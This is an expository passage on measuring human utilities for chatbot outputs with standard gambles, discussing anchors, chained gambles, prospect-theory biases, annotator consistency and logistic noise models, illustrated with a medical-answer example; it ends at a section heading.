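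> A user wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. The user will read one answer and act on it. Assistant 1 will give answer B. Assistant 2 has a 63 in 64 chance of giving answer A and a 1 in 64 chance of giving answer C. Which assistant should the user ask?

The developer starts with a 1 in 2 chance of C. If the annotator chooses B, u(B) must be above the chance of A, and if they choose the gamble, it must be below. Each new question uses the middle of the remaining range. The cautious person, with u(B) = 0.99, would answer as follows:

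| Question | Chance of C | Choice | Remaining range for u(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | B | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | B | 0.875 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | B | 0.938 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | B | 0.969 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | B | 0.984 to 1 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | Gamble | 0.984 to 0.992 |

Seven consistent answers leave a range less than 0.01 wide, but the largest acceptable chance of harm could still be anything from 1 in 128 to 1 in 64. Preventing one harmful answer could therefore be worth anywhere from 63 to 127 improvements from B to A. When u(B) is close to 1, the developer should judge precision by the ratio between the ends of the range for 1 − u(B), because 1 − u(B) determines how many small gains can justify one serious failure.

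One careless answer can ruin the search. Suppose the cautious person picks the gamble by mistake in the first question. The developer will then look for u(B) between 0 and 0.5, and the person will refuse every gamble that follows, so the estimate will end up just below 0.5. If people answered each question correctly 90% of the time, they would get all seven right only 48% of the time. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* cites evidence that people repeat the same risky choice only about 75–85% of the time on average. Many of these changes of mind probably happen near the point of indifference, where they have little effect on the estimate. Still, if the estimate ends up right next to a limit set by a single early answer, the developer should ask that question again.

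### Choosing the anchors

The anchors should span the outputs the developer wants to compare. In Wakker and Deneffe's health example, the anchors are 80 years in perfect health and immediate death. For a chatbot, sensible anchors would be the best and worst answers that the policies being considered might actually give.

The questions are much harder to answer when the worst anchor is far too bad. Suppose C would make the user ill for a few days, but the developer uses a fatal answer as the worst anchor. If C has a utility of 0.999 on this new scale, the cautious person's u(B) would be 0.99999. They would then have to choose between gambles with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which few people can distinguish from 1 in 50,000.

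It is safer to keep C as the anchor and measure the fatal answer separately. The developer offers C for certain against a gamble that gives A with probability p and the fatal answer otherwise. Since u(C) = 0, indifference means

0 = p · 1 + (1 − p) · u(fatal), so u(fatal) = −p / (1 − p).

Someone who is indifferent at p = 99.9% gives the fatal answer a utility of −999. Utilities can lie outside 0 to 1, so the developer doesn't have to start again if an output is worse than C.

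The anchors must also be concrete. If one annotator imagines that C leads to a headache and another imagines a stay in hospital, their answers will differ even if they have the same attitude to risk. Stating the consequences solves this, but it also changes what the developer measures. Describing the harm as certain overstates how bad C is on average, because some users will ask a pharmacist before acting on it.

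### Chaining gambles

Sometimes the difference between two outputs is too small to measure against the anchors. Suppose answer S is the same as A but has a spelling mistake. The cautious person might risk only a 1 in 2,000 chance of C to avoid the mistake. The developer can instead offer S for certain against a gamble between A and B. If the person is indifferent when the chance of B is 5%, then

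u(S) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.99 = 0.9995.

The loss from the spelling mistake is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the developer has measured a 1 in 2,000 risk using only chances of 5% and 1%. Errors in the person's answers also multiply. If the person had answered 10% and 2%, the loss would have come out at 0.002, four times as large.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, works out how random errors spread under different procedures. In a standard gamble with fixed anchors, a mistake affects only the outcome in question. In a tradeoff sequence of n steps, each answer depends on the one before, and the variance of the error in the i-th utility is proportional to

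i · (1 − i/n).

With four steps, the middle utility has a third more variance than its neighbours. The errors grow and then shrink along the sequence because the researcher sets the first utility to 0 and the last to 1, so only the utilities between them can be wrong. Wakker and Deneffe had expected the errors to keep growing.

For long lists of outcomes, Blavatskyy recommends finding the midpoint between two known outcomes, then the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. This also needs adjustable outcomes, but a developer can apply the same principle by measuring new outputs between outputs with known utilities. If D lies between B and C, and the person is indifferent between D and a gamble with a 60% chance of B, then u(D) = 0.6 × u(B). An error of 0.01 in u(B) shifts u(D) by only 0.006. Building a scale outwards from a small gap is much riskier, because each gap is a multiple of the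 previous one.

### Gambles over life situations

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) chained standard gambles over outcomes described in words. They recruited 300 people in the UK and described five lives, with death as a sixth outcome. In the best life, the person loves their well-paid job, enjoys time with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. In the worst life, they are physically unable to work, always lonely and often short of money.

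Each gamble used three neighbouring outcomes, so a participant might choose between the second-best life for certain and a gamble on the best or the third-best. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2. Each time the participant refused the gamble, that chance fell, first to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in 1,000,000. Pictures and comparisons helped people understand the probabilities. For example, 1 in 100 is the chance that a UK adult aged 20–49 will die within ten years. Participants could also answer that they couldn't choose.

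The researchers estimated each person's point of indifference as the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the largest risk the person accepted and the smallest they refused. In each of the four gambles about people's own lives, the median result corresponded to accepting a risk of 1 in 5 and refusing 1 in 2. That puts the point of indifference at about 31.6%, which makes the loss 0.684 / 0.316 ≈ 2.2 times as important as the gain.

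Such coarse steps leave a lot of uncertainty once the gambles are chained. Someone who accepts 1 in 5 but refuses 1 in 2 could regard the loss as anywhere from 1 to 4 times as important as the gain. Suppose a participant gave this answer in all four gambles. With death at 0 and the best life at 1, the midpoints give the second-best life a utility of 0.97. The same answers are also consistent with 0.80, if every loss mattered as much as the gain, and with 0.997, if every loss mattered four times as much.

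Cooper and colleagues therefore added four gambles about participants' own lives whose outcomes were not all neighbours. These extra answers can reveal inconsistencies that a chain with just enough questions can't. An expected-utility model with random errors, fitted to all eight answers, met a common standard of good fit for 53% of participants.

About 83% of participants completed every gamble, and 90% completed all those that didn't involve death. Those who couldn't finish mentioned a lack of context, discomfort with questions about death, and difficulty deciding for others. The last complaint referred to a second set of gambles, in which participants chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. Participants were more cautious in this set. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median importance of losses relative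 to gains was 4.0, compared with 2.2 in the first set. Developers should therefore tell annotators who will receive the output, because annotators may accept more risk for themselves than for other users.

The study shows that most people can answer standard gambles about outcomes described in a short paragraph, even without supervision. Gambles about medical or programming answers may be harder, since annotators must understand the answers to judge them. The probabilities would also need to be more finely spaced. The cautious person is indifferent at exactly 1 in 100, and the study's list goes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, with nothing in between.

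### Comparing different prompts

Standard gambles on a single prompt can't show how much that prompt matters compared with others. For this, a developer could describe two models that differ on two prompts and state how likely a user is to send each one:

> A user is about to send one request. There is a 1 in 11 chance that they will ask about the two medicines and a 10 in 11 chance that they will ask for a birthday poem. Depending on the request, Assistant 1 would give medical answer A or the poor poem, and Assistant 2 would give medical answer B or the good poem. Which assistant should the user have?

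Let m be the chance of the medical request, with a(medical) and a(poem) again standing for the value of each prompt's whole range. At the point of indifference, the expected gain from the better medical answer equals the expected gain from the better poem:

m · a(medical) · (u(A) − u(B)) = (1 − m) · a(poem).

If the cautious person is indifferent at m = 1/11, then a(poem) = 0.1 × 0.01 × a(medical), the same 1 to 1,000 ratio as in the earlier example. Using C instead of B would give the same ratio, but the person would be indifferent at a 1 in 1,001 chance of the medical request. B makes the question easier to judge because the two differences in quality matter about equally. The drawback is that the answer depends on u(B). If we know only that u(B) is between 0.984 and 0.992, a(poem) could be anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.0016 times a(medical).

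The developer has to state how likely each request is. Wakker and Deneffe point out that when the value of an outcome depends on which event occurs, choices can't separate an event's probability from the importance of what happens in it. Here the events are the two requests. An annotator who guessed that few people ask about medicines would give the same answers as one who thought medical advice was unimportant.

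Whitfill and Slocum ran a similar comparison with real outputs. They hired experienced labellers to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, and analysed 401 cases. They kept the difference this small because a labeller might need weeks to decide between two complete chatbots. They wanted to check which training method selected the model people preferred, so they did not estimate a utility scale from these choices. Still, the experiment suggests that people can compare models when the differences fit on a page.

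If the developer links many prompts in a chain, the first to the second, the second to the third and so on, errors build up along it. Linking every prompt to the same reference prompt takes the same number of questions and leaves any two prompts at most two links apart. But a reference prompt about medicines would be hard to compare with trivial requests, so the developer might need a few reference prompts of different importance. For a chatbot that answers millions of different prompts, the developer would also have to group the prompts and assume that those in the same group matter equally.

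### Choosing the next question

The cautious person's first few answers in the search were predictable, so the developer learned little from them. An answer that the developer is 99% sure of in advance provides only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with up to 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

The best starting point therefore depends on what the developer already knows. If half of the previous annotators had a point of indifference above 97%, the next search should start at 97% instead of 50%. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Evgeniou, Johnson and colleagues (2013) developed a method that chooses each question to be as informative as possible, using the variation between people and allowing for errors in their answers.

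Errors matter because guessing alone can make a person's answer unpredictable. Suppose the developer thinks that u(B) is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.99, and that the log-odds of choosing B are 100 times u(B) minus the gamble's expected utility. If the gamble has a 98% chance of A, a person will choose B 73% of the time if u(B) is 0.99 and 27% of the time if it is 0.97. One choice of B raises the odds in favour of 0.99 from 1:1 to 2.7:1, and three independent choices of B raise them to 20:1. A developer should expect to ask several similar questions near the threshold, and to mix them with others so that annotators don't just repeat their last answer.

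To measure a whole curve, the developer also has to choose which output to ask about. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* (Bertani, Boukhatem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the curve and repeatedly halves the largest distance between them. In a simulation and two experiments, they used it to measure how people weight probabilities, and found that it predicted participants' choices better than other procedures. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* gives limits on the error of an estimated utility curve, which depend on the lotteries people compare. These limits could help developers design sets of questions, although the paper's numerical tests used a simulated decision maker. Applying either approach to a chatbot's outputs would be new.

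### How many outputs to calibrate

If every output needed its own search, each annotator would have to answer 7,000 questions to cover 1,000 outputs. A developer could avoid this by assuming that utility is an increasing function of the existing reward score, so that two outputs with the same score have the same utility. The developer would then need the gamble questions only to determine the shape of that function.

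For the cautious person, an output with a score of 3.5, halfway between B and A, must have a utility between 0.99 and 1, so there is little point in asking about it. An output with a score of 1.5, halfway between C and B, could have a utility anywhere between 0 and 0.99, so it is the one to measure next. If its utility turns out to be 0.9, the largest remaining uncertainty is between scores of 0 and 1.5. The developer can continue until no gap in utility is larger than, say, 0.1. The middle of each gap is then within 0.05 of the true value. Nine well-chosen outputs between the anchors would be enough, which means 63 questions if each search takes seven. The tradeoff experiments that Blavatskyy reviews measured even fewer points, with sequences of four to six steps per person.

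In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) also learn a utility curve over known rewards, but they infer it from how people act in a sequential task. They prove that very different curves can fit the same behaviour in a single environment, and that knowing all of a person's best strategies in every possible environment would determine the curve. The practical lesson is to vary the gambles. They tested their approach on 15 people with monetary rewards, where it is reasonable to assume that equal rewards have equal value.

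The assumption that utility depends only on the score is doubtful for text. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a spelling error and dangerous health advice could lower the score by the same amount, and any curve over the scores would then treat them as equally bad. A developer can check for this by running standard gambles on several pairs of outputs that have the same score but different kinds of faults. If the utilities within a pair differ, factual errors and matters of style need separate curves. Using one curve for several prompts also assumes that a given score means the same thing on each prompt, which a few cross-prompt questions could test.

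## How reliably people judge gambles

The formulas for converting a point of indifference into a utility assume that people obey the independence axiom and weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions for decades, mostly with gambles over money, and found that many people violate both. This is a serious problem for outputs like the adequate medical answer, whose utility depends on how people react to a 1 in 100 chance of harm.

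### The certainty effect

In the usual version of Allais's problem, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

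No utility function allows both answers. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million means

u(1m) > 0.89 · u(1m) + 0.10 · u(5m), or 0.11 · u(1m) > 0.10 · u(5m),

and the second choice implies the opposite. The two problems differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The independence axiom says that this shared part shouldn't matter.

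Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, called people's extra liking for sure outcomes the certainty effect. In one of their problems, which Athenarium's *Prospect Theory* retells, 95 people chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and four in five took the certain amount. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, about two-thirds preferred the larger prize. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by the same number can't change which option is better.

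A standard gamble always compares a certain outcome with an uncertain one. If people are especially drawn to certainty, they will demand better odds before giving up answer B, and the developer will overestimate u(B).

### Probability weighting

Kahneman and Tversky's later theory, cumulative prospect theory, replaces each probability with a decision weight. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, describes the usual finding as an inverse S-shaped curve, on which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A common formula for the curve comes from the economist Drazen Prelec:

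w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values bend the curve more. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets γ at 0.61 to simulate a typical person. At that value, an 80% chance counts as 67%, a 25% chance as 30% and a 20% chance as 26%.

These weights reproduce both majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problem, even for someone who values money in proportion to its amount. An 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,680 to this person, so they take the certain 3,000. When both chances are divided by four, the chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,050 and the chance of 3,000 about 885, so they choose the larger prize. A researcher who assumed expected utility would wrongly infer from the first choice that this person's u(3,000) is more than 0.8 times u(4,000), which implies a curved utility function.

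The same mistake can happen with the medical answers. With u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, a person who weights probabilities is indifferent when u(B) equals w(p) rather than p. The table shows what different answers would imply with γ = 0.61. The ratios compare the loss from B to C with the gain from B to A.

| Chance of A at indifference | Ratio at face value | Corrected u(B) | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
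| 50% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| 97% | 32 | 0.89 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.94 | 16 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.985 | 67 |

If the cautious person's answer of 99% reflects this kind of weighting, they are treating a 1 in 100 chance of harm as if it were about 6 in 100, and the loss from B to C is only 16 times the gain from B to A. After correcting for this, the policy that gives C 20% of the time is still worse than always giving B, because 0.80 is less than 0.94. But any policy that gives A between 94% and 99% of the time and C otherwise is now better than always giving B, whereas it would be worse if we took the 99% at face value.

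The corrections are largest where developers most need precision, and they depend on the formula. The value of 0.61 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's work in 1992, but they estimated it for a different curve,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With this curve and the same γ, an answer of 99% implies a u(B) of 0.91 and a ratio of about 10. Tung and colleagues also simulate people with a stronger tendency, using Prelec's curve with γ = 0.5, which would give a ratio of about 9.5.

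Stott compared how well 256 versions of the theory fit people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles. Each version combined a value function, a weighting function and a model of random error. The best version used Prelec's weighting curve, so that curve is a reasonable default. But the best function for one component depended on the functions chosen for the others, so a developer who takes a weighting curve from one study and an error model from another may get the wrong correction.

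### Gains and losses

People also judge outcomes relative to a reference point, such as what they already have. In a demonstration reprinted in the magazine Financial Advisor, Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine having received $1,000, then offered a choice between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. In this group, 84% took the certain gain. Another group imagined having received $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In that group, 69% took the gamble. In both cases, the certain option leaves people with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000.

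Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. Tung and colleagues' typical simulated user multiplies them by 2.25, again following Tversky and Kahneman. This matters if an annotator thinks of B as the answer users already have, so that A is a gain and C a loss. Leaving probability weighting aside, indifference at 99% then means

0.99 × (u(A) − u(B)) = 2.25 × 0.01 × (u(B) − u(C)),

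which makes the loss from B to C 44 times the gain from B to A. If the person also weights probabilities as the simulated users do, the ratio falls to about 7. A developer could therefore get anything from 7 to 99 out of one answer, depending on which habits the annotator has.

The wording of a question may affect which reference point people use. "Should we replace the current assistant, which gives B?" encourages people to see C as a loss more obviously than "Which of these two new assistants should the user ask?" does. Giving each version to different annotators would show whether the wording matters.

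### Different methods give different utilities

If people followed expected utility, every elicitation procedure would recover the same utility scale. In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested this by asking the same people for certainty equivalents and for matching probabilities. For example, someone who values a 50% chance of £100 at £40 should answer 50% when asked what chance of £100 is as good as a certain £40. People's answers to the two questions were systematically inconsistent.

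Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that when people are asked what probability of winning would make a gamble as good as a certain amount, they treat the certain amount as already theirs. If the choice is between £40 for certain and a gamble that pays £100 or nothing, they see the gamble as a chance to gain £60 or lose £40, and loss aversion makes them demand better odds. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and there is no probability weighting, a person whose true utility for £40 is 0.5 would ask for a 69% chance of winning instead of 50%. The standard gamble for text outputs also asks people to match a probability, so it is exposed to this effect.

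Even the basic pattern of risk attitudes may depend on how preferences are elicited. Prospect theory predicts that people will seek risk when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoid it when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001) tested this fourfold pattern with simple gambles, using different elicitation methods and repeated evaluations. The pattern appeared when participants priced gambles, but not when they chose between a gamble and its expected value. This is some reason to prefer choices to stated values. It also shows that a weighting curve estimated from prices may not apply to choices.

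With text, a developer can check whether the method changes the estimates by comparing standard gambles with lottery equivalents, in which neither option is certain. Consider a person whose true u(B) is 0.94 and who weights probabilities by Prelec's curve with γ = 0.61. In a standard gamble, they are indifferent between B for certain and a 99% chance of A, otherwise C, which gives u(B) = 0.99. If the alternative is instead a 50% chance of B, otherwise C, they are indifferent when the chance of A is about 45.8%. Dividing 45.8% by 50%, as expected utility requires, gives u(B) = 0.92, which is slightly too low but closer to the true value. Lottery equivalents would therefore remove most of the distortion if people's weights followed this curve. Even if they don't, a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason not to take either at face value.

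### How often people repeat a choice

People can also contradict themselves when asked the same question again. The 75–85% range mentioned earlier comes from *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, which credits it to an experiment by the economist John Hey. Hey's own figure appears to have been higher, since *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) gives it as 89.8% for consecutive rounds of the same questions.

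The lower range fits Spicer and colleagues' own results. In their first experiment, 155 people went through 47 pairs of gambles four times and made the same choice in 80.7% of comparisons between rounds. In the second, 28 people went through 72 pairs twelve times, over three sessions in a week, and the figure was 76.0%. Spicer and colleagues also cite 79% from an earlier study that used some of the same gambles. Stott's review of eight papers found that people were consistent in 70% to 90% of their choices.

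If people have a stable preference and make independent errors at a constant rate, two answers to the same question agree when both are right or both are wrong. Consistency of 80% therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 11.3%, not 20%, since 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 80%.

Errors cluster around the point of indifference. Stott reproduces results from a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people small gambles. One participant was offered a one-third chance of winning a prize and a two-thirds chance of losing 5 cents. The participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents, and the acceptance rate rose smoothly in between. The width of this range shows how finely the person can distinguish the options. In their first experiment, Spicer and colleagues likewise found that people chose more consistently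 when the gambles' expected values were further apart.

People may judge gambles no less consistently than they answer ordinary questions. PPC Land (2026) reports that the political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King found, using evidence from 59 surveys, that about 23% of respondents change their answer when a survey repeats a question word for word. Better wording and stricter filtering of respondents did not meaningfully reduce this. A developer should plan for repeated questions whatever kind of judgement annotators are making.

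Practice makes choices more consistent, but perhaps because people come to rely on a simple rule rather than because they judge gambles better. In both of Spicer and colleagues' experiments, people repeated their earlier choices more often as they went on, whether or not the questions came in the same order, but their choices moved no closer to expected value or expected utility. In the first experiment, 88% of participants chose the gamble with the higher average payoff less often over time, and 78% increasingly chose the gamble with the lower chance of its worst outcome. *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (Hey, 1999) found that noise decreased with repetition for some people and remained high for others.

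An annotator who uses this rule in a standard gamble will choose B whenever the alternative has any chance of C, so their seven answers will be perfectly consistent. The developer will conclude that u(B) is above 0.99, although the annotator hasn't weighed anything. The developer can expose the rule by adding a question in which the chance of C is tiny, such as 1 in 10 million. They can also offer two gambles that both contain C, one with a slightly higher chance of harm but a far higher chance of an excellent answer.

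### Do standard gambles predict behaviour?

Lazzati and Metelli compared people's standard gambles with how the same people said they would act in a more complicated task. Their 15 participants, all members of a research lab, described their strategy for a game with five moves and four levels. Higher levels paid more. At each move, a player could:

- take the normal payment and stay at the same level
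- take double the payment, with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level
- take nothing, with a 1 in 3 chance of moving up a level.

A player who always took the normal payment would earn €150 from the starting level, while one move at the top level could pay €1,000. Participants knew all the odds. Lazzati and Metelli asked each person what they would do at different levels, at different points in the game and with different amounts already won. Ten of the 15 changed their choice when only the amount they had already won was different.

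Each participant also answered eight standard gamble questions, giving the probability at which a chance of winning €5,000, or otherwise nothing, would be as good as a guaranteed amount between €10 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli drew a utility curve through these answers. They then calculated the percentage by which the expected utility of the participant's strategy fell short of the maximum possible under that curve. This shortfall would be close to zero if the curve described the participant well and the participant planned well.

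| Utility curve | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square of the winnings | 45% |
| Proportional to winnings | 28% |
| Each person's own standard gambles | 22% |
| Square root of the winnings | 13% |

The personal curves did better than the proportional one for ten people, worse for three and the same for two, so the gambles carried some information about behaviour. But one fixed square-root curve for everybody did better on average. It outperformed the standard gambles for all but two participants in Lazzati and Metelli's figures, although they write that it did so for every participant. The standard gambles were slightly better for participant 4 and much better for participant 10, whose shortfall was 2% with the gambles and 25% with the square root.

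The square root isn't necessarily closer to people's true utility. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that it may suit this game but generalise poorly, and that people can't easily carry their attitude to a single gamble over to five linked decisions. The percentage measure may also favour flat utility curves. If utility hardly changed with winnings, nearly all strategies would have similar expected utilities, and nobody's shortfall could be large. The experiment is still a useful model for developers, who could test whether utilities elicited from gambles on medical answers predict which of two assistants the same people would choose.

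### Risk or complexity?

All these findings may have less to do with risk than with the difficulty of the questions. In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea tested this by pairing lotteries with riskless "mirrors". A participant might see a set of boxes containing different amounts of money. The lottery paid the contents of one random box, while the mirror paid the average of all the boxes. Both versions gave the same information, which was equally hard to combine, but the mirror had a single correct value, so a dislike of risk couldn't explain mistakes in valuing it. Oprea found that people misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, with similar signs of probability weighting and loss aversion.

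Critics, including the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, responded that most participants got comprehension questions wrong, and that those who understood the task valued the mirrors much more accurately. If people thought the mirrors were lotteries, they would be expected to treat them alike. A defender of the complexity explanation could answer that misunderstanding is one way complexity affects choices. The disagreement matters for elicitation because clearer instructions would fix confusion about the rules, but not the difficulty of combining many numbers.

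*Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* gives a different reason to suspect that complexity affects people's choices. In that theory, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the lottery's outcomes. Standard estimates for the participants implied that weights should change by 20–40% when the ranking changed, but the tests rejected this prediction. The paper explains its results by an aversion to complexity, and treats the certainty effect as a special case of that aversion. A certain outcome is the simplest lottery, so people may choose answer B over a gamble partly because answer B is easier to think about.

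Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt developed a numerical measure of complexity that researchers can compute for any pair of lotteries. It predicts how often people will fail to identify the lottery with the higher expected value, using features such as how differently the two options spread their outcomes. They found that complexity made choices much noisier, and that this noise could look like risk aversion. A developer could use such a measure to remove needlessly difficult questions. But they built it for amounts of money, which have an objectively correct average, and an excellent answer and a harmful one have no average. For the same reason, a developer couldn't construct one of Oprea's mirrors from text.

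If complexity is the main cause, Prelec's curve describes how people respond to a particular question format rather than a stable trait. Developers then shouldn't use γ from money experiments to correct answers about text. They would have to estimate γ in their own format or make the questions easy enough to need little correction.

### Described and experienced odds

People choose differently when they read the odds of a gamble than when they learn them from experience. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave one group written descriptions of gambles and let another group learn about them by drawing outcomes. When the choice was between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4, 36% of those who read the descriptions chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who drew outcomes first. A 2018 review of many such experiments by Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap, which was larger when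 one of the options was certain.

People who learn from samples tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are, partly because small samples often miss them. Showing annotators sampled answers would therefore tend to make u(B) too low, while stating a 1 in 100 chance of harm would tend to make it too high.

Laidlaw and Russell cite this gap as a reason to infer preferences from real decisions instead of asking people about abstract comparisons. Although real decisions avoid artificial questions, a doctor who has never seen a rare complication may act as though it didn't exist, so their decisions won't necessarily reveal how bad they think it is. Showing annotators examples of rare failures labelled with their measured rates would avoid this problem, although the certainty effect and probability weighting could still affect their choices.

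### Longer outputs and possible remedies

In money experiments, participants can easily see that 4,000 is better than 3,000. Annotators must read several answers, notice and remember their faults, and then weigh the probabilities. People judge texts inconsistently even when there are no probabilities to weigh. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) found a high level of inconsistency in the human judgments of document relevance that researchers use to test search engines. People are therefore probably less reliable at judging gambles over long answers than money experiments suggest, but nobody can say by how much without testing annotators on the same texts.

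The developer can separate reading errors from attitudes to risk by first asking annotators to read and rank A, B and C without any odds. Anyone who ranks C above B has either missed the error or disagrees about the medicine, so their choices between gambles wouldn't measure their caution. The gamble questions can then refer to the answers by short labels, with the full text available, so annotators don't have to reread everything.

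Questions in which one lottery dominates the other can also expose careless answers. Spicer and colleagues included such questions and excluded anyone who failed more than about one in six of them, which removed 11 of 166 people in the first experiment and one of 29 in the second. An annotator who passes these checks is paying attention but may still weigh probabilities incorrectly.

There is less evidence for other remedies than their popularity suggests. Ali and colleagues showed classifier errors as charts with counts out of 100, and Cooper and colleagues explained probabilities with pictures and familiar comparisons. Most participants in both studies could answer the questions, but neither study tested the same questions without these aids. Hey showed probabilities as segmented circles and found higher consistency than Spicer and colleagues found with written fractions. But Hey compared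 only consecutive rounds, which are usually more consistent, so comparing the two results isn't a fair test of pictures.

Reducing the number of outcomes per gamble has the best theoretical support, since it makes the arithmetic easier. But consistency was slightly lower in Spicer and colleagues' second experiment, which used two outcomes per gamble instead of three. They attribute this to the longer gaps between many of the repetitions. Practice has the clearest measured effect on consistency, though it may just help people settle on a rule. A developer could find out what works for text by randomly assigning annotators to different formats and comparing both the utilities and the consistency of the answers.

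### Errors or preferences?

How to correct for these departures from expected utility depends on whether they are mistakes. If a person would choose differently after understanding the odds, the developer should try to remove the effect of probability weighting and then average utilities with the true probabilities. If the person values certainty for its own sake, removing the effect would override their preference. Their preferences would then violate the independence axiom, so no reward function could represent them when policies are ranked by average reward.

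Camerer reports that many well-informed participants refuse to change choices that violate expected utility and reject the axioms instead, which is hard to dismiss as confusion. But animals violate expected utility in the same way as people, and Camerer suggests that the cause may therefore be something simple, perhaps in perception. A developer could learn more by showing annotators that two of their answers conflict, explaining why expected utility treats the questions as equivalent, and asking whether they want to change either answer. The explanation would have to be neutral, or annotators might revise their answers just to please the interviewer.

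Someone who takes a certain million avoids the regret of having gambled it away. But a chatbot user who receives answer C usually doesn't know that another assistant would have given B, so the annotator may be worrying about regret that the user will never feel. This is a reason to correct for that worry. Reliability can still be valuable for other reasons. For example, a pharmacist who knows that an assistant always gives adequate answers can plan how to check them. The developer should then include that benefit in the description of the outcomes rather than rely on annotators' preference for certainty to capture it.

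An unnecessary correction would also cause a serious error. If the cautious person takes probabilities at face value, changing u(B) from 0.99 to 0.94 would make preventing a harmful answer look about one-sixth as important as it is to them. A developer who can't tell which value is right can rank the policies under both, and needs to find out whether the person misjudged the odds only if the rankings differ.

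## Estimating the utility scale from noisy answers

A statistical fit finds the utilities that make the whole set of answers most probable, and it uses contradictions between answers to estimate how noisy they are. A search that halves the range after each answer has no good way to use those contradictions.

### A logistic model for gambles

The usual model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each output's score with the expected utility (EU) of a lottery. The probability that a person chooses lottery W over lottery Y is

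P(W over Y) = σ((EU(W) − EU(Y)) / s),

where s is the noise scale. When s is small, the person nearly always picks the lottery with the higher expected utility, and when s is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss. Bo Chen and Jia Liu derive this formula in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. They assume that the person adds an independent random error to each lottery's expected utility and picks the larger total. The errors represent lapses of attention, changes of mood and misread questions.

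Suppose a developer repeatedly offers answer B against a gamble on A and C. Half of the choices favour B when the gamble gives a 99% chance of A, and 90% favour B when it gives a 90% chance of A. An even split means the expected utilities are equal, so u(B) = 0.99. A 90% share corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so (0.99 − 0.90) / s = 2.2 and s is about 0.041.

Answers to the second gamble alone could not have determined u(B), because they would fit both a u(B) of 0.99 with a noise scale of 0.041 and a u(B) of 0.92 with a noise scale of 0.009. Even with both gambles, a precise estimate needs many answers. With 100 independent answers to each question, the 95% margin of error for u(B) is about 0.016, which gives a range from 0.974 to 1.

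A gamble with a 100% chance of A is simply A, so the model also predicts choices between single outputs. It predicts that people choose A over B 56% of the time, because (1 − 0.99) / 0.041 is only 0.24, but they do so 73% of the time. It also predicts that they choose C over B about once in 30 billion comparisons, but they do so 5% of the time. Single-output questions therefore need at least their own noise term. In this example, a single separate noise term would still not fit, because the choices between A and B imply a noise scale of 0.01 and those between B and C imply 0.34. It is more practical to describe single-output choices with Bradley–Terry scores and estimate a separate curve that converts scores to utilities.

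The noise may also vary across gambles. A person might distinguish risks by their ratio, so that 1 in 1,000 seems as far from 1 in 100 as 1 in 10 does. A model with this kind of noise fits the two gambles above as well as the constant-noise model does. Asking another question with the chance of harm lowered to 1 in 1,000 could distinguish the models, because the ratio model predicts that only 10% of choices would favour B, while the constant-noise model predicts 45%.

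### Fitting a whole utility curve

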